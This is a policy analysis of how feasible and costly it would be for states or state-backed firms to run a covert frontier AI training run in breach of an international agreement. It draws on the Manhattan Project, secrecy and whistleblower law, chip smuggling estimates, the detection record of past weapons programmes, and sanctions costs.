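An intelligence agency would probably have other work for the chips after the training run. Reusing them saves far more than cheap land does, because a cluster with no later use costs several times as much as the run.

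### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented case of a government hiding a huge technical project. It cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. At its peak, the project accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP.

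The same share of American GDP today would be roughly $125 billion a year, enough for about 40 training runs at the top of the cost range. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project that combines the AI hardware already in the United States with future purchases. It would have about 27 million H100-equivalents and could do around $3\times10^{29}$ operations in 100 days, about 600 times as many as it took to train Grok 4. But it would take chips away from every major AI company, so it couldn't stay secret. A state that wants secrecy must keep its project far smaller than it can afford.

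Congress paid for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a "blank check". A company's board of directors or underwriters would probably not accept such an arrangement.

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 workers at its peak, but turnover was high. At Hanford, the plutonium site, a fifth of the construction workers left each month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used hiring records to estimate that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945.

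Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* describes cities that were left off maps. One of them, Oak Ridge, had 75,000 residents, and most workers there had no idea what they were making. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most. A state could limit knowledge of a covert training run in the same way, since the people who pour concrete and install cooling pipes don't need to know what the chips will compute.

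People on the Manhattan Project still talked. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaks from September 1943 onwards, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). If about 100,000 people worked on the project at any one time, that is about one case a year for every 130 workers, well above the leak rate suggested for AI companies.

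Most of the leaks were careless remarks, though, and the government could stop them from spreading. It reprimanded the speakers, usually with a warning about the Espionage Act, and wartime censors had asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy. The project's official history gives patriotism and loyalty to the troops as the main reasons people kept quiet. A government secretly breaking a peacetime treaty might find its staff less willing to keep quiet.

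The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked on Congress and the American public but not on the Soviet Union, which had sources inside Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. If a treaty had entitled the Soviet Union to know about the bomb, the project would have counted as exposed before the first test.

### When disclosure is a crime

An employee of an American AI company has some legal protection when reporting a covert training run to the right authority, but someone who reveals a classified run, even to the party that has a right to know, could go to prison for decades.

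| Law | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US Espionage Act | Giving defence information to someone not entitled to it | 10 years per count |
| US Espionage Act | Giving it to a foreign government, intending to harm the US or help that government | Life, or death in some cases |
| US Invention Secrecy Act | Publishing an invention under a secrecy order | 2 years |
| China's Criminal Law | Disclosure of state secrets by an official | 7 years |
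| China's Criminal Law | Illegally giving state secrets to a foreign organisation | Life, or death in the gravest cases |

In the United States, a presidential order sets out which information officials may classify. It forbids them to classify anything in order to conceal a violation of law, but officials hiding a banned training run could say that they were classifying the model's military uses. An employee who thought they had broken the rule still wouldn't be free to publish the information.

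The Espionage Act of 1917 has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to five years and three months for sending one classified report to a news site.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies even to private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If an agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold both the patent and the application for as long as the secrecy order lasts (Federal Register, 2025).

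At the end of fiscal 2017, 5,784 secrecy orders were in force under the Invention Secrecy Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). The patent office issued 132 new ones that year, 39 of them to private inventors. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a lower figure, about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications. The Act would do little to hide a training run because AI developers mostly keep their training methods as trade secrets rather than try to patent them. It would be more useful against an outsider who independently found the same method and wanted to patent it.

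China revised its State Secrets Law in 2024. The law restricts where people with access to secrets can travel and work, and the limits continue for a set period after they leave the job. The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are sensitive but are not state secrets.

Some Chinese AI researchers face travel limits even though they work for private companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had handed over their passports. An American company can't impose similar limits on a researcher who wants to resign and join a competitor. A firm's secret gets harder to keep as the number of former insiders grows, and a state could prevent much of that growth by controlling staff departures.

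### What an intelligence employee may lawfully do

US intelligence staff can report wrongdoing, but only through a few approved channels. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor with an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law or a false statement to Congress, can take it to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Employees can also approach the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and follow instructions on handling secrets.

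Other rules forbid retaliation against people who use these channels, but employees mostly have to seek enforcement within the executive branch, where superiors at their own agency may have approved the secret.

The process can also stall. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received it weeks later, after the inspector general had told the committees that it existed.

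For a covert training run, the larger problem is that these channels end at Congress, while the parties with a right to know would be foreign governments or an international inspectorate. A complaint could also be pointless if the president had already briefed a few congressional leaders in secret, because it would tell them nothing new. It is also unclear whether breaking an AI agreement would violate US law. That would depend on whether the Senate had approved the agreement as a treaty or Congress had written its limits into a statute.

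A treaty could require each country to protect people who report to the inspectorate. This would formally remove the threat of prosecution, but employees would have to trust a government that was already breaking the treaty to honour that protection. The problem is worse in China, where employees have no independent court or legislature to turn to.

### Edward Snowden

Snowden was 29 and working for a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii when he copied many classified documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. He knew he could go to prison, so he flew to Hong Kong before the first stories appeared. Prosecutors charged him with two offences under the Espionage Act and one of theft, which together carry up to 30 years. He has lived in Russia ever since.

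Snowden says he raised concerns inside the NSA first. The agency says it found only one relevant email, in which he asked about legal authorities. As a contractor, he had weaker protection against retaliation than an NSA employee. The intelligence committees already knew about the phone-records programme he most objected to. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that the programme had been unlawful, but the charges against him remain.

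The threat of prison did not stop Snowden, but it may have deterred others for years. PRISM had run for six years before he revealed it, several times as long as a covert training run would take. In August 2013, the NSA's director said the agency planned to cut about 90% of its system administrators and automate their work, so that fewer people could do what Snowden did.

Agencies referred 120 leaks of classified information to the Justice Department in 2017, when about four million people held clearances. That gives a rough leak rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ per person per year, less than a tenth of the $4\times10^{-4}$ used for AI companies. With 200 insiders over two years, the lower rate reduces the chance of exposure by staff from 14% to about 1%.

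The estimate is probably too low, because everyone in a covert AI project would know something a journalist would print, and most people with clearances don't. At ten times the rate, the chance of a leak would be 11%. States therefore seem to have an advantage over firms in keeping staff quiet, but its size is uncertain.

### What secrecy costs a government

Background checks are cheap. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company* puts a priority investigation for a top-level clearance at $6,361 in fiscal 2026, so clearing 1,000 people would cost about $6 million. DCSA (2025), the defence agency that carries out most of these investigations, planned to hold its prices steady for 2027.

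Waiting for the clearances costs far more. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that a Top Secret clearance now takes 243 days on average, including 97 days for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, when officials decide whether to approve the person. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 57 days for the investigation, but this covers only the fastest 90% of cases.

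The gap between 57 and 97 days suggests a few cases take extremely long. If both figures described the same group of applicants, the slowest tenth would wait about 460 days for the investigation alone. AI researchers may well be common in that tenth, since many have studied or worked abroad and have relatives in other countries. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the average time for a first-time Top Secret clearance kept rising from 2022 to 2025.

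Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a run that starts 243 days late has to be about 2.9 times as large to keep its place relative to the frontier. A government can avoid much of this delay by starting with people who already have clearances, such as staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, but few of them are likely to have trained a frontier model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip production. That is few enough for other governments to try to track them.

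American clearances normally require citizenship, which shrinks the group further. The think tank MacroPolo found that only 37% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States, while 38% had earned it in China. Some of those who studied in China have since become American citizens, so the requirement excludes fewer researchers than the percentages alone would indicate. This is less of a problem for China, because most of its AI researchers are Chinese citizens.

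A government can make exceptions to its rules when it badly wants someone. Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first nuclear reactor, didn't become an American citizen until July 1944, well into the Manhattan Project. But such exceptions carry risks. Klaus Fuchs, another émigré with a clearance, spied for the Soviet Union.

Dividing a project into compartments, so that people know only what they need for their own task, also slows the work. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example from Los Alamos, where young army technicians ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months and invented better methods themselves.

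That is nine times as fast, though secrecy wasn't the only reason for the slow start, since they also learned to run several problems at once. Secrecy might also slow AI research if the engineers who see a training run behave strangely can't discuss it with the people who prepared the data. A state could let everyone in a small team see everything, as Los Alamos partly did for its scientists, but then any leaker or spy could reveal much more.

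Secure buildings are the largest expense. The NSA's data centre in Utah, begun in 2011, reportedly cost about $1.5 billion to build and can draw 65 megawatts. That is about $23 million per megawatt, compared with something like $10 million for commercial data centres of the time. Electrical faults delayed its opening by about a year.

If a similar difference applied to a 170-megawatt training site, the extra cost would be $2.2 billion. Some of the difference may be unrelated to security, so this is probably an upper estimate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese-made components that could be compromised. Replacing them could delay a secure site by years.

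The table expresses these costs in terms of the concealment premium. Its figures assume 1,000 people with clearances, including 300 researchers who each cost $1 million a year and do no useful work while they wait.

| Item | Cost | Added to $m$, $3 billion run | Added to $m$, $0.5 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | $6 million | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Researchers' pay for 243 days | $200 million | 0.07 | 0.4 |
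| Secure building, one year of a 20-year life | $110 million | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Secure building, no use after one run | $2.2 billion | 0.7 | 4.4 |

The delay could matter more than anything in the table. If a state caught up by paying for a run 2.9 times as large, that alone would add 1.9 to $m$.

### Chips

China's government could easily pay for a frontier run but might not be able to get the chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that the company's problem was bans on chip shipments, never money, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Chinese production can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

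China still has plenty of chips for one run. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, implies that the country had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that this total matters less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer, and concludes that China can match training runs that use about 100,000 of them. That many were enough to train Grok 4 in a little over three months. A state can order companies to pool their chips, but the more companies it involves, the more people learn that something is happening.

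China could also lawfully buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 Nvidia H200s under a rule that the United States issued in January 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The American government would have records of who bought these chips, which would make them less useful for a covert run.

Chips that entered China in breach of export controls lack such records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing capacity at the time and 3% of the world's.

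Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. The first started with indictments and news reports of missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then adjusted for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, which gave a median of 530,000.

The second estimate multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, giving 700,000. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but they rely on some of the same reports. The first estimate also depends heavily on two alleged cases that account for almost 90% of the known total, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

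Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025) put the median for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The three ranges overlap widely, but the later estimates drew on the CNAS one, so they don't independently confirm it.

The chips in these estimates are hidden from American officials and mostly belong to private buyers who use them for ordinary business. A covert state project would have to take them over and keep them hidden from inspectors.

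In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development and put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. A supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval and assumes that the United States also carries out its side competently. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains quite uncertain.

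In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, out of about 200 million worldwide. That is 0.25% of the total and would cost $15 billion to $25 billion at the cluster prices used earlier. The full interval would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million, or up to 1.4% of the total. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan as tracing 98.5% of chips and assuming the other 1.5% are hidden, which is slightly above the top of the interval.

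A count of all the chips produced so far gives a looser limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips can be traced to the company that owns them. It estimates that further work would trace all but about a million, or 5%. No single state is likely to hold all of the untraced chips, so this limit doesn't contradict the lower estimate.

A state with 500,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three weeks. But if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier run at the start of 2029 would be about 280 times as large and take the same cluster almost 16 years. Even with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a median that readers of the supplement have discussed, it would take more than five years. This is why the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to progress slowly.

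That conclusion assumes the hidden project has to match the frontier through computing power alone. Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, and methods are much easier to copy than chips. The AI Futures Project accepts this, so its plan lets the declared projects grow mainly by adding chips and limits research into more efficient methods. One critic objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might already be enough to train a dangerous system, since some estimates put the computing power of a human brain at about one H100. If so, a hidden project with 0.75% of the world's chips would be a serious threat even if all the rest were under inspection.

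## How other states find secret programmes and what sanctions cost

States have not yet made any agreement on AI training, so the closest evidence on how often other governments would discover a secret run comes from nuclear and biological weapons programmes, which also needed scarce experts, special equipment and protected sites. That record suggests that a great power hiding a training run for two years would have perhaps a 25% chance of being exposed.

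The losses states suffer after exposure vary far more. Sanctions cost Iran about a sixth of its economic output, while the Soviet Union lost almost nothing after the exposure of a secret programme with 30,000 staff.

### Six secret weapons programmes

The start dates in the table are approximate.

| Programme | Start | Exposure | Source of exposure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | A defector, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik | At least 30,000 staff |
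| South African nuclear weapons | 1974 | 1993 | The government's own announcement | Six bombs, about 300 staff at the end |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War | Thousands of staff |
| Natanz, Iranian enrichment plant | 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Room for about 50,000 centrifuges |
| Al Kibar, Syrian reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs that Israeli agents reportedly copied from an official's computer | One reactor |
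| Fordow, Iranian enrichment plant | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges |

If the chance of exposure is the same every year, the simplest way to estimate it is to divide the number of exposures by the total years in hiding. South Africa ended its programme in 1989 with the bombs still secret, so it adds 15 years and no exposure. The yearly rate is then

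$$h = \frac{5}{16+15+9+2+6+3} \approx 0.098$$

or about 10%. Over two years the chance of exposure is $1-e^{-2h}$, which is 18%. This happens to equal the central estimate for a firm, although most of the firm's risk came from its own staff.

The three programmes that began in 2000 or later give a much higher detection rate (27% a year, or 42% over two years) than the older three (5% a year, or 10% over two). Satellites and inspections both improved in between. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme until 1991. That failure led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) broader inspection rights in countries that accept it.

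Some researchers argue that detection of secret weapons programmes tends to improve in bursts after a crisis, while the technologies that help states build weapons in secret improve steadily. If monitoring of AI agreements develops the same way, the first state to cheat will face weaker detection than states that cheat later.

Some of the apparent improvement depends on when Iran's programme is counted as starting, though. Iran began secret centrifuge work around 1985, long before it started building at Natanz. Counting from 1985 lowers the two-year estimate for all six programmes from 18% to 14%.

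### What the record can't show

The table omits programmes that nobody ever found. It includes South Africa's only because President F. W. de Klerk chose to announce it. Adding one programme that stayed hidden for 20 years would lower the two-year estimate from 18% to 13%, and adding three would lower it to 9%.

The table also has an error in the other direction, because it uses the dates when secrets became public. American, British and French intelligence had been watching Fordow for some time before their leaders announced it in September 2009. In an AI agreement, those governments would be the parties with a right to know, so the secret would have failed when they found the site, before the date in the table.

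Governments can also suspect a programme for years without proving it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. South Africa kept building nuclear bombs even after a Soviet satellite spotted its test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977 and foreign pressure led it to abandon the site.

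In the calculation, $p$ should be the chance that other states get evidence strong enough to make them act, which is lower than the chance that they suspect something.

Biopreparat also shows how well a closed state can stop its staff from talking. Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about $1.5\times10^{-6}$ per person per year for 30,000 insiders over 16 years, a twentieth of the rate estimated for Americans with security clearances. Many employees knew only a small part of the work, so the rate among those who understood it was probably higher. Even so, a foreign government might have to wait a very long time for an insider to come forward.

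### Finding an AI project

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs a lot of power and cooling, and a building large enough for satellites to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres of this size are easy to find, that those with 10,000 chips are probably still fairly easy to find, and that those with 1,000 might escape notice. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious because it considers states that conceal their sites. It concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that other states couldn't fully rule it out.

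Imagery is also better at finding a building than at showing what happens inside. American analysts had noticed the building at Al Kibar before 2007 but couldn't tell that it contained a reactor until they saw photographs of the interior. An AI site could be even harder to interpret, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model gives off heat like any other data centre, whereas enriching uranium or extracting plutonium produces detectable emissions or requires conspicuous facilities.

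Supply records avoid some of this problem. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so chip deliveries should be easier to track than deliveries of centrifuge parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

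*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies also look for AI researchers whose behaviour changes suddenly, industrial sites that a state could convert, and companies that might be fronts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds intercepted communications and financial records of chip rentals or hiring. Stolen files may be the most useful evidence, as they were at Al Kibar, because a message can reveal a training run's purpose as well as its location.

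Scher still expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace. About half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s, and no known technique could reliably find every cluster that small. This is a serious problem for an agreement that bans research, but less so for one that limits frontier training, because a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips.

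### Why inspectors would still need informants

Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe rely on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They need little new technology, so states could start using them at short notice.

But a government could limit a covert run to a few loyal people and watch them closely, so a whistleblower might have no phone or computer that was safe to report from. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that each state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the state couldn't tell who had talked. Inspectors could also show employees what their government had declared about their work and ask if it was accurate. An engineer who didn't know the training was illegal might then point out that the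 declared run was smaller than the real one.

The number of potential informants depends on how the state hides the run. A hidden run in a known data centre involves researchers, cluster operators and the officials who ordered it. A secret data centre adds builders, guards and suppliers. Tampering with monitoring equipment requires hardware security specialists, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. Inspectors could plausibly identify and interview most of the leading specialists.

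Whistleblower programmes and interviews work best when the suspected state cooperates. Intelligence agencies can work without its cooperation, and they have often alerted the IAEA to violations.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies on intelligence from member countries for similar reasons. They say no international body has ever had its own spying capability strong enough to reassure everyone. They also think such a capability is unnecessary, because a country that fears superintelligence already has strong reason to watch its rivals.

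The draft relies on whistleblowers because intelligence agencies may be unable to see inside places such as military bases. The people working there might fear what they are building. Members would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel, and any contract forbidding them to report would be void. The draft doesn't offer whistleblowers money, since governments could see that as paying citizens to betray their country.

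If a member had credible evidence against a site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so as drafted, either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, but according to Scher no member has ever done so.

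### More monitoring exposes more secrets

States could raise $p$ by agreeing to more inspections, but they may have good reasons to refuse. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

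In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) uses this episode to argue that better monitoring can make an AI agreement harder to reach. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold. To check a declaration, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing for a war, and which sites work for its military.

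As analysis improves, a rival can learn more from harmless-looking reports by combining them with satellite images and job advertisements, or by storing them until it has better tools. A state that fears this will share less. The other side then becomes less certain that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the deal demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley proposes systems that reveal whether a state has complied and almost nothing else, and that let the state check what inspectors have learned. No one yet knows whether such systems would work against a hostile government. Until someone shows that they do, great powers may refuse the verification layers that seem strongest in theory, leaving other states to rely on ordinary spying for much of their detection.

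Inspectors would also have to work fast, since finding a run after the state has trained and copied the model doesn't count towards $p$.

A 25% chance of detection within two years seems reasonable for a great power. This is above the long-run 18%, because an agreement would give other states chip records and some inspections. It is well below the recent 42%, because Iran and Syria were weaker countries already under suspicion. For a middle power that imports nearly all its chips, 40% seems more realistic, since the exporting country would know roughly how many chips the importer should have.

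### What sanctions cost Iran and Russia

The penalties for the secret weapons programmes varied widely. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Soviet leaders and imposed no sanctions. Israel bombed Syria's Al Kibar site in September 2007. The IAEA reported Syria to the United Nations Security Council in 2011, but the council did nothing. Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait when inspectors uncovered its programme.

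Sanctions cost Iran the most, but they came slowly. The UN imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after Natanz was exposed, and the most damaging ones came only in 2012. That year the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and Iran's main banks lost access to the SWIFT payments network. Iran's oil exports roughly halved.

In 2017, the economist Orkideh Gharehgozli estimated the damage sanctions did to Iran by comparing it with a weighted combination of similar countries that had faced no such sanctions. Over three years, Iran's real GDP had fallen more than 17% below that of the combined countries. Its economy was worth about $600 billion in 2011, so the loss had reached roughly $100 billion a year.

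Dario Laudati and Hashem Pesaran used newspaper coverage to measure the intensity of sanctions over a longer period, from 1989 to 2019. They found that Iran's economy grew by about 3% a year and would have grown by 4 to 5% without sanctions. Compounded over thirty years, that gap would leave the economy 25 to 44% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Russia's case suggests that a larger economy can absorb much more. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted Russia's trade in energy and technology. Many forecasters expected output to fall by around 10% that year, but it fell by less than 2%, and military spending then helped the economy grow by about 4% in both 2023 and 2024. The US Treasury estimated in December 2023 that the economy was over 5% smaller than forecasters had predicted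 before the invasion. That gap would also be about $100 billion a year, although the war itself caused some of it.

Covert training might provoke a much milder response than an invasion would. The United States sanctioned India for its 1998 nuclear tests but lifted most of the sanctions within about three years. Delay also weakens deterrence, because leaders who expect sanctions ten years after exposure, as in Iran's case, may assume that their successors will have to deal with them.

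### Losing access to chips

A ban on chip sales could take effect much faster than a trade embargo. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members could easily sell chips to one another but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. They could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. A country that lost membership would keep the chips it had, but chips typically stay useful for only a few years.

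China has less to lose here because the United States already restricts which chips it can buy. The January 2026 rule allows nearly 900,000 H200s, which would cost about $36 billion at the cluster prices used earlier. If China couldn't buy them, it would keep that money and lose only the chips' value above their price. If chips are worth 50% more to their owner than they cost, that loss would be about $18 billion.

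The United Arab Emirates depends far more on American goodwill. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. On the same assumption, losing one year's supply would cost about $10 billion, or nearly 2% of GDP, while the equivalent loss for China is about 0.1% of GDP. China also makes some AI chips, whereas the Emirates would have no replacement.

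### Sabotage

Other states might attack the project instead of punishing the country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that major powers may soon deter one another from building superintelligence because each knows the other could disable its most dangerous AI projects. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), attacks could escalate from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip factories.

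This kind of deterrence works only if each state can both detect and damage the others' projects. A project nobody has found is safe from attack, so secrecy weakens the deterrence. But a saboteur doesn't need evidence that would persuade an international council. Israel bombed Al Kibar more than three years before the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says it is describing a situation that may arise, not calling for an attack on anyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that the threat could slow both sides down, but warns that if AI projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only credible threat left. Each side would then have to decide whether to start a war over a training run.

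Sabotage and bombing have had mixed results against nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009, but Iran replaced them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz and Fordow, in June 2025. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting the much larger secret programme in the table. An attack on a declared AI project could likewise push the next one into secrecy.

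### Great powers and middle powers

The table gives rough one-year losses for a great power with a GDP of $20 trillion, about the size of China's, and a middle power with a GDP of $600 billion.

| Loss, in billions of dollars | Great power, central | Great power, high | Middle power, central | Middle power, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 20 | 200 | 12 | 102 |
| Chips it can no longer buy | 9 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
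| Destruction of the hidden site | 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 238 | 26 | 116 |
| Total as a share of GDP | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4% | 19% |

The central estimates assume that sanctions cost the great power 0.1% of GDP and the middle power 2%. The high estimates use 1% for the great power and 17%, Iran's figure, for the middle power. The great power also loses half of its permitted chip imports in the central case and all of them in the high case. The hidden site has 100,000 chips in every case except the great power's high case, where it has 500,000. At the low end, the cost to a great power could realistically be close to zero, as it was for the Soviet Union.

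The dollar totals are similar in the central case, but the middle power loses about 25 times as much relative to its economy. It also has few ways to retaliate. By contrast, when China announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports in October 2025, the United States agreed to a trade truce within weeks. Rhodium Group and the Atlantic Council, two American research organisations, estimated in 2023 that heavy sanctions on China in a crisis over Taiwan would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at risk, including much that belongs to the countries imposing the sanctions.

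The great power's expected loss is about $8 billion with a 25% chance of detection, and the middle power's is about $10 billion with a 40% chance. Both are well above the $0.5 billion to $3 billion cost of a frontier run, though a great power could consider $8 billion a small price for a military advantage.

### Is a covert project worth starting?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario of an agreement between the United States and China, a covert AI project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. The group puts the chance of doing both at less than 10%.

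That figure looks reasonable given how long the project would need. The group calculates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that a state training on its hidden chips would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Other states would find the project within ten years 62% of the time at the historical rate of exposure, and 93% of the time at the rate since 2000. Even at the lower rate, the chance of success is below 10% if a project that stays hidden has less than a one-in-four chance of progressing fast enough.

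The project could still be worth starting. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, the chance of exposure is 62%, exposure costs $33 billion and the hidden chips cost $20 billion. The project would break even if success were worth about $400 billion more to the state than complying. That is 2% of China's GDP, and a government that expected lasting military dominance might value it far more highly. The group's conclusion holds only if exposure costs much more than sanctions and a destroyed data centre.

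The largest additional loss is probably the agreement itself. If the United States caught China cheating, it could drop its own limits and go back to racing with far more chips.

While it lasted, the agreement would slow the United States down, which would benefit China whether China complied or cheated. A reader of the group's blog argued that this slowdown meant China would gain from cheating whatever happened, but the benefit mostly cancels out because it is part of both China's payoff from cheating and its lawful alternative $D$. Cheating also puts the benefit at risk, since exposure could end the slowdown early.

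The objection is stronger when it concerns who would sign. A government that would otherwise have refused any limits might join just to slow its rival, and cheat from the start. The slowdown also makes a hidden model more valuable, because the rival's models are weaker than they would have been. If the cheating is exposed only after eight years, the state will have benefited from it throughout that time.

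A country that is behind in AI has the most to lose if the agreement collapses, because its rival would pull further ahead. The leader might lose very little, or even welcome the end of the limits. Daley similarly argues that a country expecting its lead to become permanent has little reason to join and accept monitoring.

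## State-backed firms and government contractors

A government that wanted a secret frontier model would probably need private companies to build it, because they employ most of the skilled researchers and own most of the code and chips. A company that agreed would gain its own government's protection, but other governments could still punish it. An analyst therefore can't simply apply the cost estimates for a private firm or for a state, because the result depends on who still has a right to know about the training run and who would face the consequences if it were exposed.

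### What leading labs already do in secret

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Nvidia, that agreed to put AI on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that one of these networks handles information up to the secret level and that it wasn't clear how the department would use the tools. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, questions how much Congress and the public learn about that use.

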